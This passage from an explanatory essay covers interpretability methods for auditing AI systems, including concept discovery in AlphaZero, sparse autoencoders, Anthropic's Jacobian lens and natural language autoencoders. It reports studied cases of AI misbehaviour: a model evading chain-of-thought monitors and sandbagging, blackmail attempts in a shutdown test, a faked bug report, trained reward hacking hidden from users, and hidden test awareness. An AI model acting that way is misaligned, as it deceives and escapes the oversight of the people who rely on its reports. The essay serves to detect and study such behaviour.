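For example, suppose k is 1, the direction from human games is (1, 0), and the direction from AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.5, 0) from the earlier example lies along the human direction, so its error there is 0. Its error with AlphaZero's direction is 0.16, so it scores −0.16 and fails. The vector (0, 1) has an error of 1 with the human direction and 0.36 with AlphaZero's, so it scores 0.64 and passes. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error at every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every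 10,000 candidates, about 175 would pass both filters.

A positive score shows that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than the human games in the sample, but it doesn't show that the concept is unknown to people. Grandmasters may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent, and such an idea could look new. Any positive score also counts, however small the advantage.

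One vector may also stand for two ideas that often occur together. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), studied this with artificial images of coloured shapes. As she strengthened the association between red and triangles in the images, their concept vectors became entangled. The vector for "red" then seemed more important to a network's recognition of striped triangles. People can catch that error because "red" and "triangle" have names and anyone can draw a blue triangle, but with an unnamed chess concept, nobody knows which ideas to separate.

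### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1 they tried to find the best move without help. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In phase 3 they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The puzzles were split at random between phases 1 and 3. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

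| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The journal prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the six-point gain it reports for this player fits 7 of 16. Together, the four players solved 13 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it. Nearly half of the extra 11 came from the first player.

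One of the puzzles shows what they had to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. If Black's pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

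Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero is novel in how it combines familiar ideas and in the positions where it applies them. In a second puzzle for the same concept, White pushes a pawn in front of its own king to gain space. The grandmaster who saw these puzzles called the pawn push "not natural", and improved from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

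Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. To learn more, they graphed how their concept vectors relate to vectors for known chess concepts. The graph linked this concept to "space" and "recapture", which fit the puzzles but don't come close to defining the concept.

#### How much the study supports

All four players improved, and the researchers call the result a proof of concept, acknowledging that the sample is small. They report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, however those 11 puzzles are distributed among the concepts. The gain might still be significant, but by a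 much smaller margin. Results from the same player are also unlikely to be independent.

The larger weakness is that the grandmasters had no control group, although the student networks had a comparison group that learned from random positions. The grandmasters may have improved because they had warmed up, or because phase 2 taught them to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but argue that elite players are less prone to it because they look for unobvious moves anyway. A second group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before phase 3 would have shown how much of the gain depended on the concepts.

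An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero plays far better than any person and anyone can test a move by playing out the game. In a field without such a check, the same design would measure only how well people had learned to imitate the system. An auditor who used it to study a trading program, for example, could train experts to repeat the program's mistakes.

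Outsiders can examine the puzzles, which Schut and colleagues published. They cannot repeat the search for concepts, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

### Sparse autoencoders

The AlphaZero method needs a search procedure that ranks lines of play, and most AI systems have nothing like it. Sparse autoencoders need only a model's activations, and researchers use them to produce a large dictionary of features without specifying in advance what any feature should represent.

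A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation h in two steps:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The first step, the encoder, turns h into a list of feature strengths f. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The second step, the decoder, adds up the columns of W_d in proportion to those strengths, and gives ĥ, an approximation of h. Each column of W_d is therefore a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

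‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so the network learns to use only a few at a time. The constant λ sets the balance.

Suppose a dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The first direction with strength 3 and the second with strength 4 describe the activation exactly, with a total strength of 7. The third direction alone also describes it exactly, with strength 5, so this description has a lower penalty. As is typical, the dictionary has more directions than the activation has numbers, so concepts that share the same few numbers can have separate features.

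The penalty also introduces a small distortion. With λ = 0.1, the best strength for the third direction is 4.95 instead of 5, because a slightly weaker feature reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error.

#### Giving the features names

Training produces each feature as a direction without a name, so a researcher usually labels it by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. If the top 16 chess positions all contained a threatened rook, the researcher might call it a "rook threat" feature. Language models can also write these labels, and can cover far more features than people could.

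Training a sparse autoencoder requires no human concepts, but people rely on them when they label its features. A person who looks at 16 positions will try to match them to something familiar. A feature for a new idea is likely to look like noise or get the name of the nearest familiar idea, so a sparse autoencoder can find a new concept without anyone noticing. Schut and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty because they could recognise useful concepts by their effect on a student, before anyone had described them.

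#### A test on a chess program

Poupart (2024) combined the two approaches in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*. He used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Each input to his sparse autoencoder joined the activation for a starting position to the activation for a later position in either a preferred or a rejected line of play.

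He divided the features into common ones, c, and differentiating ones, d, and added a term to the training objective:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected lines, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The first part pushes the common features to take the same values for both lines. The second penalises any differentiating feature that is active for both. The common features should then describe the starting position, and the differentiating ones should describe the plans.

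Poupart shows one feature that seems to respond to the protection of pieces and another to rook threats. He says he cherry-picked them. Chess players already have both concepts, and he did not test whether the features were novel or teachable.

His checks on the whole dictionary were less encouraging. He trained a linear classifier to tell from the features whether a position came from a preferred or a rejected line. Its F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy and is at most 1, was 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally frequent. Both sets of features therefore did poorly, and those designed to capture plans did only slightly better than those designed to ignore them.

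The features' activation rates showed other problems. Of the common features, 153 responded to fewer than 0.1% of positions, and 119 of the differentiating features responded to more than 10%. Some common features had effectively memorised particular lines of play. The program also flips the board when Black is to move, so some features had one meaning for White and another for Black.

### How sparse autoencoders compare with simpler methods

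Sparse autoencoders build on decades of work on describing signals with a few elements from a dictionary. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using them by mid-2024 to extract features from language models with billions of weights. Older methods can also find concepts without labels. One of these, non-negative matrix factorisation, describes activations as sums of a small number of factors and allows no negative amounts. McGrath and colleagues used it on AlphaZero and found several factors that people could interpret.

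The survey by Barez and colleagues lists several ways in which sparse autoencoders fail. Some matter more to an auditor than others:

- Dead features almost never become active. They waste space in the dictionary but rarely mislead anyone.
- Splitting divides one concept among several features. An "exposed king" feature might become separate features for open files, missing pawns and attacking queens, and an auditor who found one of them would underestimate how often the concept occurs.
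- Absorption leaves gaps in a general feature. If a feature for "exposed king with queens on the board" takes over those cases, the general feature for exposed kings stays silent in them, and its silence no longer shows that the king is safe.
- Features can also change with the random starting weights. Two auditors with the same activations could then obtain different dictionaries, and each might find something that the other had missed.

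These faults would be easier to accept if sparse autoencoders clearly did better than simpler methods at practical tasks. In 2025, the AxBench benchmark compared ways of steering language models. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), it found that prompting and fine-tuning often outperform interpretability methods. A developer who wants a model to talk more about a subject will often get better results by asking it to, or by training it further, than by strengthening a feature inside it.

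This result is less directly relevant to the search for unknown concepts. Prompting and fine-tuning both require someone to say what the model should do, so neither can reveal a concept that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder could still be worth running to generate ideas for tests, even if it performed worse in every such comparison.

The result still counts against relying on what a sparse autoencoder finds. Researchers can score these methods only on concepts they already know. If an autoencoder handles known concepts badly, there is little reason to expect it to handle unknown ones well, and nobody has an answer to check those against. An auditor can use its features as leads, but each one needs the same tests as a probe, including controls and a causal test. A feature that appears with only one set of starting weights deserves less attention than one that appears with many.

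Researchers have since developed several variants of the method. Transcoders use sparse features to predict the output of part of a network from its input, so they describe a step in the computation rather than a single activation. Crosscoders learn features across several layers at once. Other researchers train the network itself to be sparse, so that its features are easier to separate afterwards. With all of these approaches, people still have to work out what each feature means.

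Orgad and colleagues argue that the field needs good standards of success more than it needs new methods. They want researchers to show that a finding leads to a decision or action that works, does better than standard baselines such as prompting, and holds up across different settings and random seeds. They say some recent methods for editing models with sparse autoencoders have demonstrated practical value. They say the same of the AlphaZero study, because it produced concepts that players could learn. That judgement is generous because the study had no control group, though few attempts to find unknown concepts have been tested on people at all.

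### Ways for a model to teach its concepts

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to world chess champions by example. This is close to how chess players normally train, since coaches often set puzzles on a theme, and it meant the researchers did not have to explain concepts they could not fully describe. They chose world champions because they expected the concepts to lie just beyond what the best players knew. Less expert learners might need a different kind of teaching, and even the champions had limited time.

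An auditor who learns a concept from examples may also be unable to put it into words. A grandmaster who has learned to find AlphaZero's moves, for example, may be unable to explain the idea to anyone else or write it down as a rule that someone could check. Schut and colleagues point out that people tend to interpret a new concept as an old one when it is described in ordinary words, because those words already have familiar meanings. A truly new concept may need a new term.

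In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for new words. A shared word would let people discuss a machine concept, disagree about where it applies, and look for it in other systems. But the word's usefulness would depend on the evidence for the concept. If the vector mixed two ideas, naming it would make the confusion harder to notice.

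Dialogue is another possibility. Schut and colleagues suggest that a player could try a different move in each puzzle and see how AlphaZero replies. The grandmaster who preferred to develop the bishop directly could then see what goes wrong without the detour, which AlphaZero's preferred line alone does not show. Kim and colleagues (2025) propose a version for language models, called agentic interpretability, in which the model helps a person understand it through conversation.

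In a dialogue with AlphaZero, the replies are moves, and a player can test them by playing on. A language model would reply with explanations, which could be fluent but wrong, so an auditor would need some way to check them against what happens in the model's activations.

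## Translating internal activity into words

Language models use words, so an auditor might hope to learn what a model is doing by reading what it writes. Developers run automated monitors over a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, to look for signs of misbehaviour.

Recent evidence suggests that this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. Forkast, a news site, reports that control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, and that Astra has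 a new design, called recurrent depth, that leaves less legible traces of its internal work.

These results do not show that Astra hides its intentions in ordinary use, because it evaded the monitors under instruction. OpenAI also found no evidence that it conceals messages in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but this may not mean that it behaved better. OpenAI's internal monitoring covers chains of thought as well as actions, so a model that writes down less incriminating reasoning may attract fewer flags.

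OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers had already co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Self-directed learning could weaken it further, because a reward that depends only on the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning readable.

Activations are harder for a model to leave out because it cannot produce an answer without computing them. Researchers have developed several ways to turn them directly into words.

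### The Jacobian lens

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes an activation for every token at every layer. As its last step, it multiplies the final activation by a fixed table of numbers, W_U, to score every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the network. In earlier layers, the network may hold the same information in different entries of the activation, and the resulting words often make no sense.

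In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) correct for this by estimating what the remaining layers usually do. They developed their method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The method has four steps.

1. Run the model on a prompt and pick a layer ℓ and a position t in the text.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each entry of the activation there would alter each entry of the final activation, at that position and at every later one. This table of effects is a Jacobian.
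3. Average the tables over all positions in 1,000 prompts of general text.
4. Multiply any activation from that layer by the averaged table, then apply the model's usual last step.

In symbols, the averaged table is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

where E means the average over prompts and positions. The readout for an activation h is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm rescales the list of numbers as the model normally would, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The auditor sees the highest-scoring words.

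The averaging matters because an activation can push the model towards a word for reasons specific to one text. An extra effect of 0.5 in only one of the 1,000 prompts would add just 0.0005 to the average. The average therefore reflects the activation's general tendency to make the model produce a word, immediately or later.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the later layers always swapped them. The activation (2, 1) would then reach the end of the network as (1, 2). If we leave out the normalisation, we get each word's score by multiplying its vector in W_U entry by entry with the activation and adding up the results.

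| Word | Vector | Score with the J-lens, from (1, 2) | Score with the logit lens, from (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fake | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| done | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| bread | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |

The J-lens ranks "fake" first, while the logit lens ranks "bread" first and would send the auditor in the wrong direction.

The J-lens also gives a concept vector for every word in the vocabulary, without any labelled examples. Here the vector for "fake" at the earlier layer is (1, 0), because the swap turns it into (0, 1). Erasing that direction from (2, 1) leaves (0, 1), and the lens score for "fake" falls to 0. An auditor can therefore read a word from an activation and then use that word's direction for a causal test.

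#### Does the model use what the lens finds?

*J-Space* (2026), an independent walk-through of the method, tried both lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was the start of a statement about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

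To test whether such words matter, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one direction for another inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer to a question about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps often fail, however. *J-Space* reports that in a systematic test across many questions, a swap at normal strength produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength raised this to 101.

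Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work. The contributors to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) include Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which makes those findings less likely to depend on some peculiarity of Claude.

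### What the lens found in safety tests

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. The model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens's top words included "leverage" and "scandal" as it read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement.

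"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early on, which suggested that the model represented the scenario as artificial. The researchers chose 28 such tokens, including "simulation" and "benchmark", and erased their directions from the middle layers. They then ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times.

| | Unaltered model | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning calls the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
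| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The first row shows that the unaltered model usually wrote down at some point that it recognised the test. The lens revealed this recognition earlier and made it possible to remove. The second row is more worrying, because part of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising a test, and a developer who saw no blackmail in 180 runs might have felt reassured. Even after the recognition was erased, the model refused in the great majority of runs, typically because it considered blackmail wrong.

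The main comparison is with an unaltered model. Erasing 28 unrelated words would be a useful control, as the random directions were in the Sokoban study.

Other cases involved deception that the model had not yet put into words. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in software and failed. It then inserted a bug and claimed to have found it. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its text contained any hint of deception.

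#### Readings from models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained one of them on documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then rewarded it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to.

Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary programming requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were among the lens's top ten at the start of each reply. When they forced the reply to begin with "I", these words were common in the cheating model and almost absent from a comparison model. They appeared, for example, when the user had asked only for a program to validate credit card numbers. Safety training weakened the signal but did not remove it. The lens showed no signal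 on requests unrelated to programming, which fits with the remaining misbehaviour being confined to programming.

Marks and colleagues had trained the other model to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide this from users. One supposed flaw was that recipes with chocolate earned higher scores. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even when the question was a simple multiplication. The lens found neither word in the comparison model, and the logit lens found neither in the misbehaving one.

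In both studies the researchers knew what to look for. The second model's secret appeared as two words in a list of otherwise mostly unremarkable ones, such as "chat" and "assistant". An auditor who did not know the secret would have to notice those two words and realise they mattered. Blind tests, in which nobody tells the auditor what is hidden, measure that ability much better.

### What the lens misses

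The lens can only name concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the person reading the output has to combine them. A concept with no convenient name might not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to extend the method to longer phrases, but they think their extensions need improvement.

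The lens also doesn't show how concepts fit together. A list containing "leverage", "executive" and "threat" could appear whether the model was planning blackmail or assessing the risk that somebody else was. About 25 words are typically active at once, but Dehaene and colleagues point out that many of them may be facets of a single idea, so the count can overstate the number of separate ideas.

Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the average table is too crude to read them so far from the output. In the last few layers, the lens mainly shows the next word. Even in the layers in between, some lists make no sense.

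The most serious gap is that the lens can miss processing that has become automatic. The directions it finds account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered Victor Hugo when asked to name an author who wrote in the language of the passage, but it carried on in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It evidently had a second representation of the language that the swap did not affect.

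Training could make a harmful habit automatic in the same way if it reinforced the habit enough, which is why Gurnee and colleagues say that monitoring with the lens is not sufficient. This risk seems especially relevant to self-directed learning systems, which can practise a habit an enormous number of times with nobody watching. But once someone has calculated the tables for a model, each reading takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, so a developer could use the lens to pick out suspicious transcripts for closer study.

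### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words cannot express a thought such as "this user's first language is probably Russian". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that produces whole paragraphs. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

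The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor (AR) sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original activation. If h is the activation and z the description, training aims to reduce

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is a sample from AV(h)

The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction. The verbalizer learns from a reward that is higher when its description leads to a smaller reconstruction error. Together, the two models learn to turn an activation into a paragraph of text and recover it from that text as accurately as possible.

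The researchers score the result as 1 − L/V, where V is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders in the study reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time.

#### Why the descriptions are readable

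Anthropic explains that the training counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The description does not have to be true, or even in English. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction score kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by giving both models preliminary training. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 many fragments of text and asked it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This preliminary training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then penalized the verbalizer for straying too far from its earlier style.

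The two models might still have developed a private code, in which the choice or order of words carried information that a human reader would miss. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information must have been in the ordinary meaning of the text.

In its preliminary lessons, the verbalizer imitated Claude's guesses about what another model might be thinking. Claude based these guesses on the text, without access to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study closely.

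### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoders when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a question that contained the word "vodka". The descriptions mentioned Russian at points before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the auditors changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word was not the cause. Four other transcripts, which ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, showed the same pattern.

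The auditors suspected faulty training data. Perhaps someone had translated foreign-language questions into English but not the answers, so the model had learned to guess each user's "real" language. They searched the data and found such examples. This case shows how the method can help, because the descriptions of the model's internal activity suggested a cause that the auditors could check independently. If a self-directed learning system discards its training data, this check might be impossible.

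Another case looked like dishonesty. The auditors gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculator-like tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. They referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the auditors concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, also indicated that the model had calculated the answer in advance and relied on it more than on the tool.

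#### Editing a description to run a causal test

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so researchers can also use it to change what a model does. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned it explicitly.

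The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers would bring a penalty. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single point in the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect. The edit had not mentioned odd numbers, which makes the result more convincing than if the researchers had inserted the desired answer.

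Small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and it did not seem to occur at all in the public version of the model. In a similar experiment on rhymes, editing "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. When Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check claims like this against the text, and found that broad statements about the theme were correct more often than statements about names, quotations or other details. The false claims were usually related to the subject.

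The training method helps explain the verbalizer's false claims, because it can reward them. If a description names the wrong king from the right dynasty, the reconstructor can still use the name to work out the dynasty. When the researchers deleted individual claims, deleting true ones worsened the reconstruction most on average, but deleting false claims about a related subject worsened it more than deleting false claims about an unrelated one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

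The auditors read for themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Recurring claims were true more often, but the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, not for claims such as "the model suspects a trick", which can't be checked against the text.

### Testing for false alarms

The autoencoders' most striking use is to find models that believe they are in a test but do not say so. Since the autoencoders produce false details, such as invented Korean sources, they might also falsely report that a model suspects a test.

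Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such false alarms by comparing tests with real use. They took transcripts from 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6 and picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript. A transcript counted as showing awareness if the description of any of these tokens referred to a test. In 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

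For comparison, the same procedure flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) of Anthropic's staff using the model for programming, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The comparison also included ordinary user traffic and, as a harder case, conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's rules. The rates in real use were low but not zero.

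The researchers tested for false positives, and the results are encouraging but imprecise. With two flags in 50 transcripts, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so an evaluation that scored only slightly above 5% would be weak evidence.

This comparison also cannot detect one kind of false alarm. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might add its own inferences to what it reads. For example, an activation might show only that the model is reading a multiple-choice chemistry question, and the verbalizer might add that such questions come from tests. Real programming sessions would rarely trigger that inference, so they would still produce few flags. The researchers recognise that a verbalizer could go beyond what an activation contains, but they think it has less opportunity to do so because it sees one activation rather than the whole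 text.

Two further experiments partly address this. In the first, the researchers strengthened or weakened a direction associated with being tested, and the rate of flags rose or fell accordingly. In the second, they rewrote test questions to sound like natural requests, turning a chemistry problem, for example, into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Flags became less frequent or stayed the same in all 11 rewritten evaluations, though several of the differences were too small to be meaningful. The first experiment is more informative because rewriting a question removes clues for the verbalizer as well as for the model.

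The method also misses some awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model expressed in its own writing, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a very long reply. The researchers recommend using the rates to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often a model believes it is in a test.

Sampling more tokens would take a lot of compute because each description is about 500 tokens long. Describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

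### Asking questions about an activation

An auditor who suspects something specific may prefer to ask about it directly. LatentQA, a method from Pan and colleagues, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further and called the question-answering models activation oracles.

The oracle's training requires questions about activations whose answers are already known. Researchers can get these by giving a model an instruction and recording its activations later in the conversation. In an example from Pan and colleagues' data, a user tells the model to construct a paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and is asked how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer is that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics. After training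 on many examples, the oracle should be able to answer questions about activations when nobody has supplied the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles do better if they are first trained on a more general task, such as reproducing the text that led up to an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this and also turned their own verbalizers into oracles. Both kinds of oracle beat one without this first stage of training. Reproducing text often worked about as well as the verbalizers' autoencoder training, which takes far more compute. With too much of the simpler training, however, some oracles reproduced text instead of answering the question.

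Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' oracles had two faults that would trouble an auditor. Their scores moved by as much as ten percentage points when the researchers reworded a question. They also gave confident answers with no basis. Asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made both faults worse, so better-trained oracles may be more dependable.

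Leading questions are a more general problem. Asking whether the model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer, so a "yes" is weaker evidence than an unprompted mention of Russian in an autoencoder's description. An auditor could reduce the problem by asking the same question about activations from unrelated conversations and seeing how often the oracle still answers yes. But the auditor also has to think of the question, and someone reading an English prompt seems unlikely to ask about the user's native language.

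### Systems that do not use language

Gurnee et al. and Fraser-Taliente et al. developed and tested their methods on language models. Some inputs were not ordinary prose, and Gurnee et al. were able to use the J-lens to identify a protein's function from its sequence and to recognise a face in an image. But in each case the model had a vocabulary of words, which the lens depends on.

AlphaZero has no such vocabulary. Someone could calculate the average effect of its activations on its outputs in the same way, but the readout would be a list of chess moves. The list might reveal a move the program was considering several layers before it settled on another, but it would not show why the program switched.

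Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens works on language models partly because these models can act only through words, which makes words a convenient format for intermediate results. They predict that models that can generate images may develop a visual equivalent. If they are right, a robot's most important intermediate results might concern movements and positions that have no short description in words.

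To build an autoencoder for AlphaZero, a researcher could train a separate language model to describe AlphaZero's activations, since a copy of AlphaZero cannot write. The training could start with human chess commentary. The reconstruction score would then give some indication of how much the descriptions left out. But this language model would start with the concepts that commentators already use, so it would be poorly suited to describing unfamiliar ones. A researcher could also train an oracle on questions that Stockfish's formulas can answer, such as whether a king is safe, although a probe is simpler and easier to check for those questions.

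## Following what a system learns while it is still learning

An audit describes one checkpoint. If the system keeps learning, its weights soon differ from the ones the auditor examined. The system may have learned something new, or it may have kept the same knowledge in a different form that the auditor can no longer read with the same tools. An auditor needs saved material from before and after the change to tell which happened.

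### Choosing checkpoints

The simplest plan is to save copies of the model at equal intervals, as McGrath and colleagues did to find when AlphaZero learned chess concepts. But most of a change can happen between two saves. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a small language model as it learned to solve mathematics problems for reward. About 86% of the total growth in the features that training strengthened took place in the first 50 steps. A developer who saved a copy every 100 steps would have none from the period when most of that growth occurred.

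It therefore makes sense to save checkpoints often at the start of each training stage, and before and after any change to the data, the reward or the source of tasks. Gurnee and colleagues had checkpoints from each stage of training for the model that learned to cheat at programming. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent in its J-lens readings after it had trained on documents about cheating, before it received any reward. Reinforcement learning then made them more prominent. An auditor with only the final checkpoint might have attributed the whole effect to the rewards.

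A network can also change internally before its behaviour changes. Small networks that learn modular arithmetic sometimes master their training examples early, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly succeed. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the mechanism behind the general solution and found that it had been growing throughout the apparent standstill. But the researchers used the finished network to work out what to measure, then went back to the earlier checkpoints. According to the survey, nearly all evidence of such early warnings is retrospective. This is a reason to keep old checkpoints even from uneventful periods, since an auditor may learn only later what to look for in them.

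Two sets of inputs should accompany the checkpoints: a fixed set, such as the archive of human games in the AlphaZero study, and a fresh sample of the system's recent experience, such as a few thousand games from the latest self-play.

### Why an old probe can fail

In the earlier three-number example, an exposed king produced the activation (2, 1, 5) and a safe king produced (0.5, 0, 5). Their scores on the concept vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) were 2.0 and 0.3. Suppose an alarm goes off at any score above 1.

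Further training rotates the first two entries by a quarter turn, so (x, y) becomes (y, −x). Later layers adjust to match, and the program plays exactly as before.

| | Activation after training | Old vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Rotated vector (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed king | (1, −2, 5) | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Safe king | (0, −0.5, 5) | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The alarm does not go off, and the old vector even ranks the safe king as more exposed. The program still has the information, though, because the rotated vector gives the original scores.

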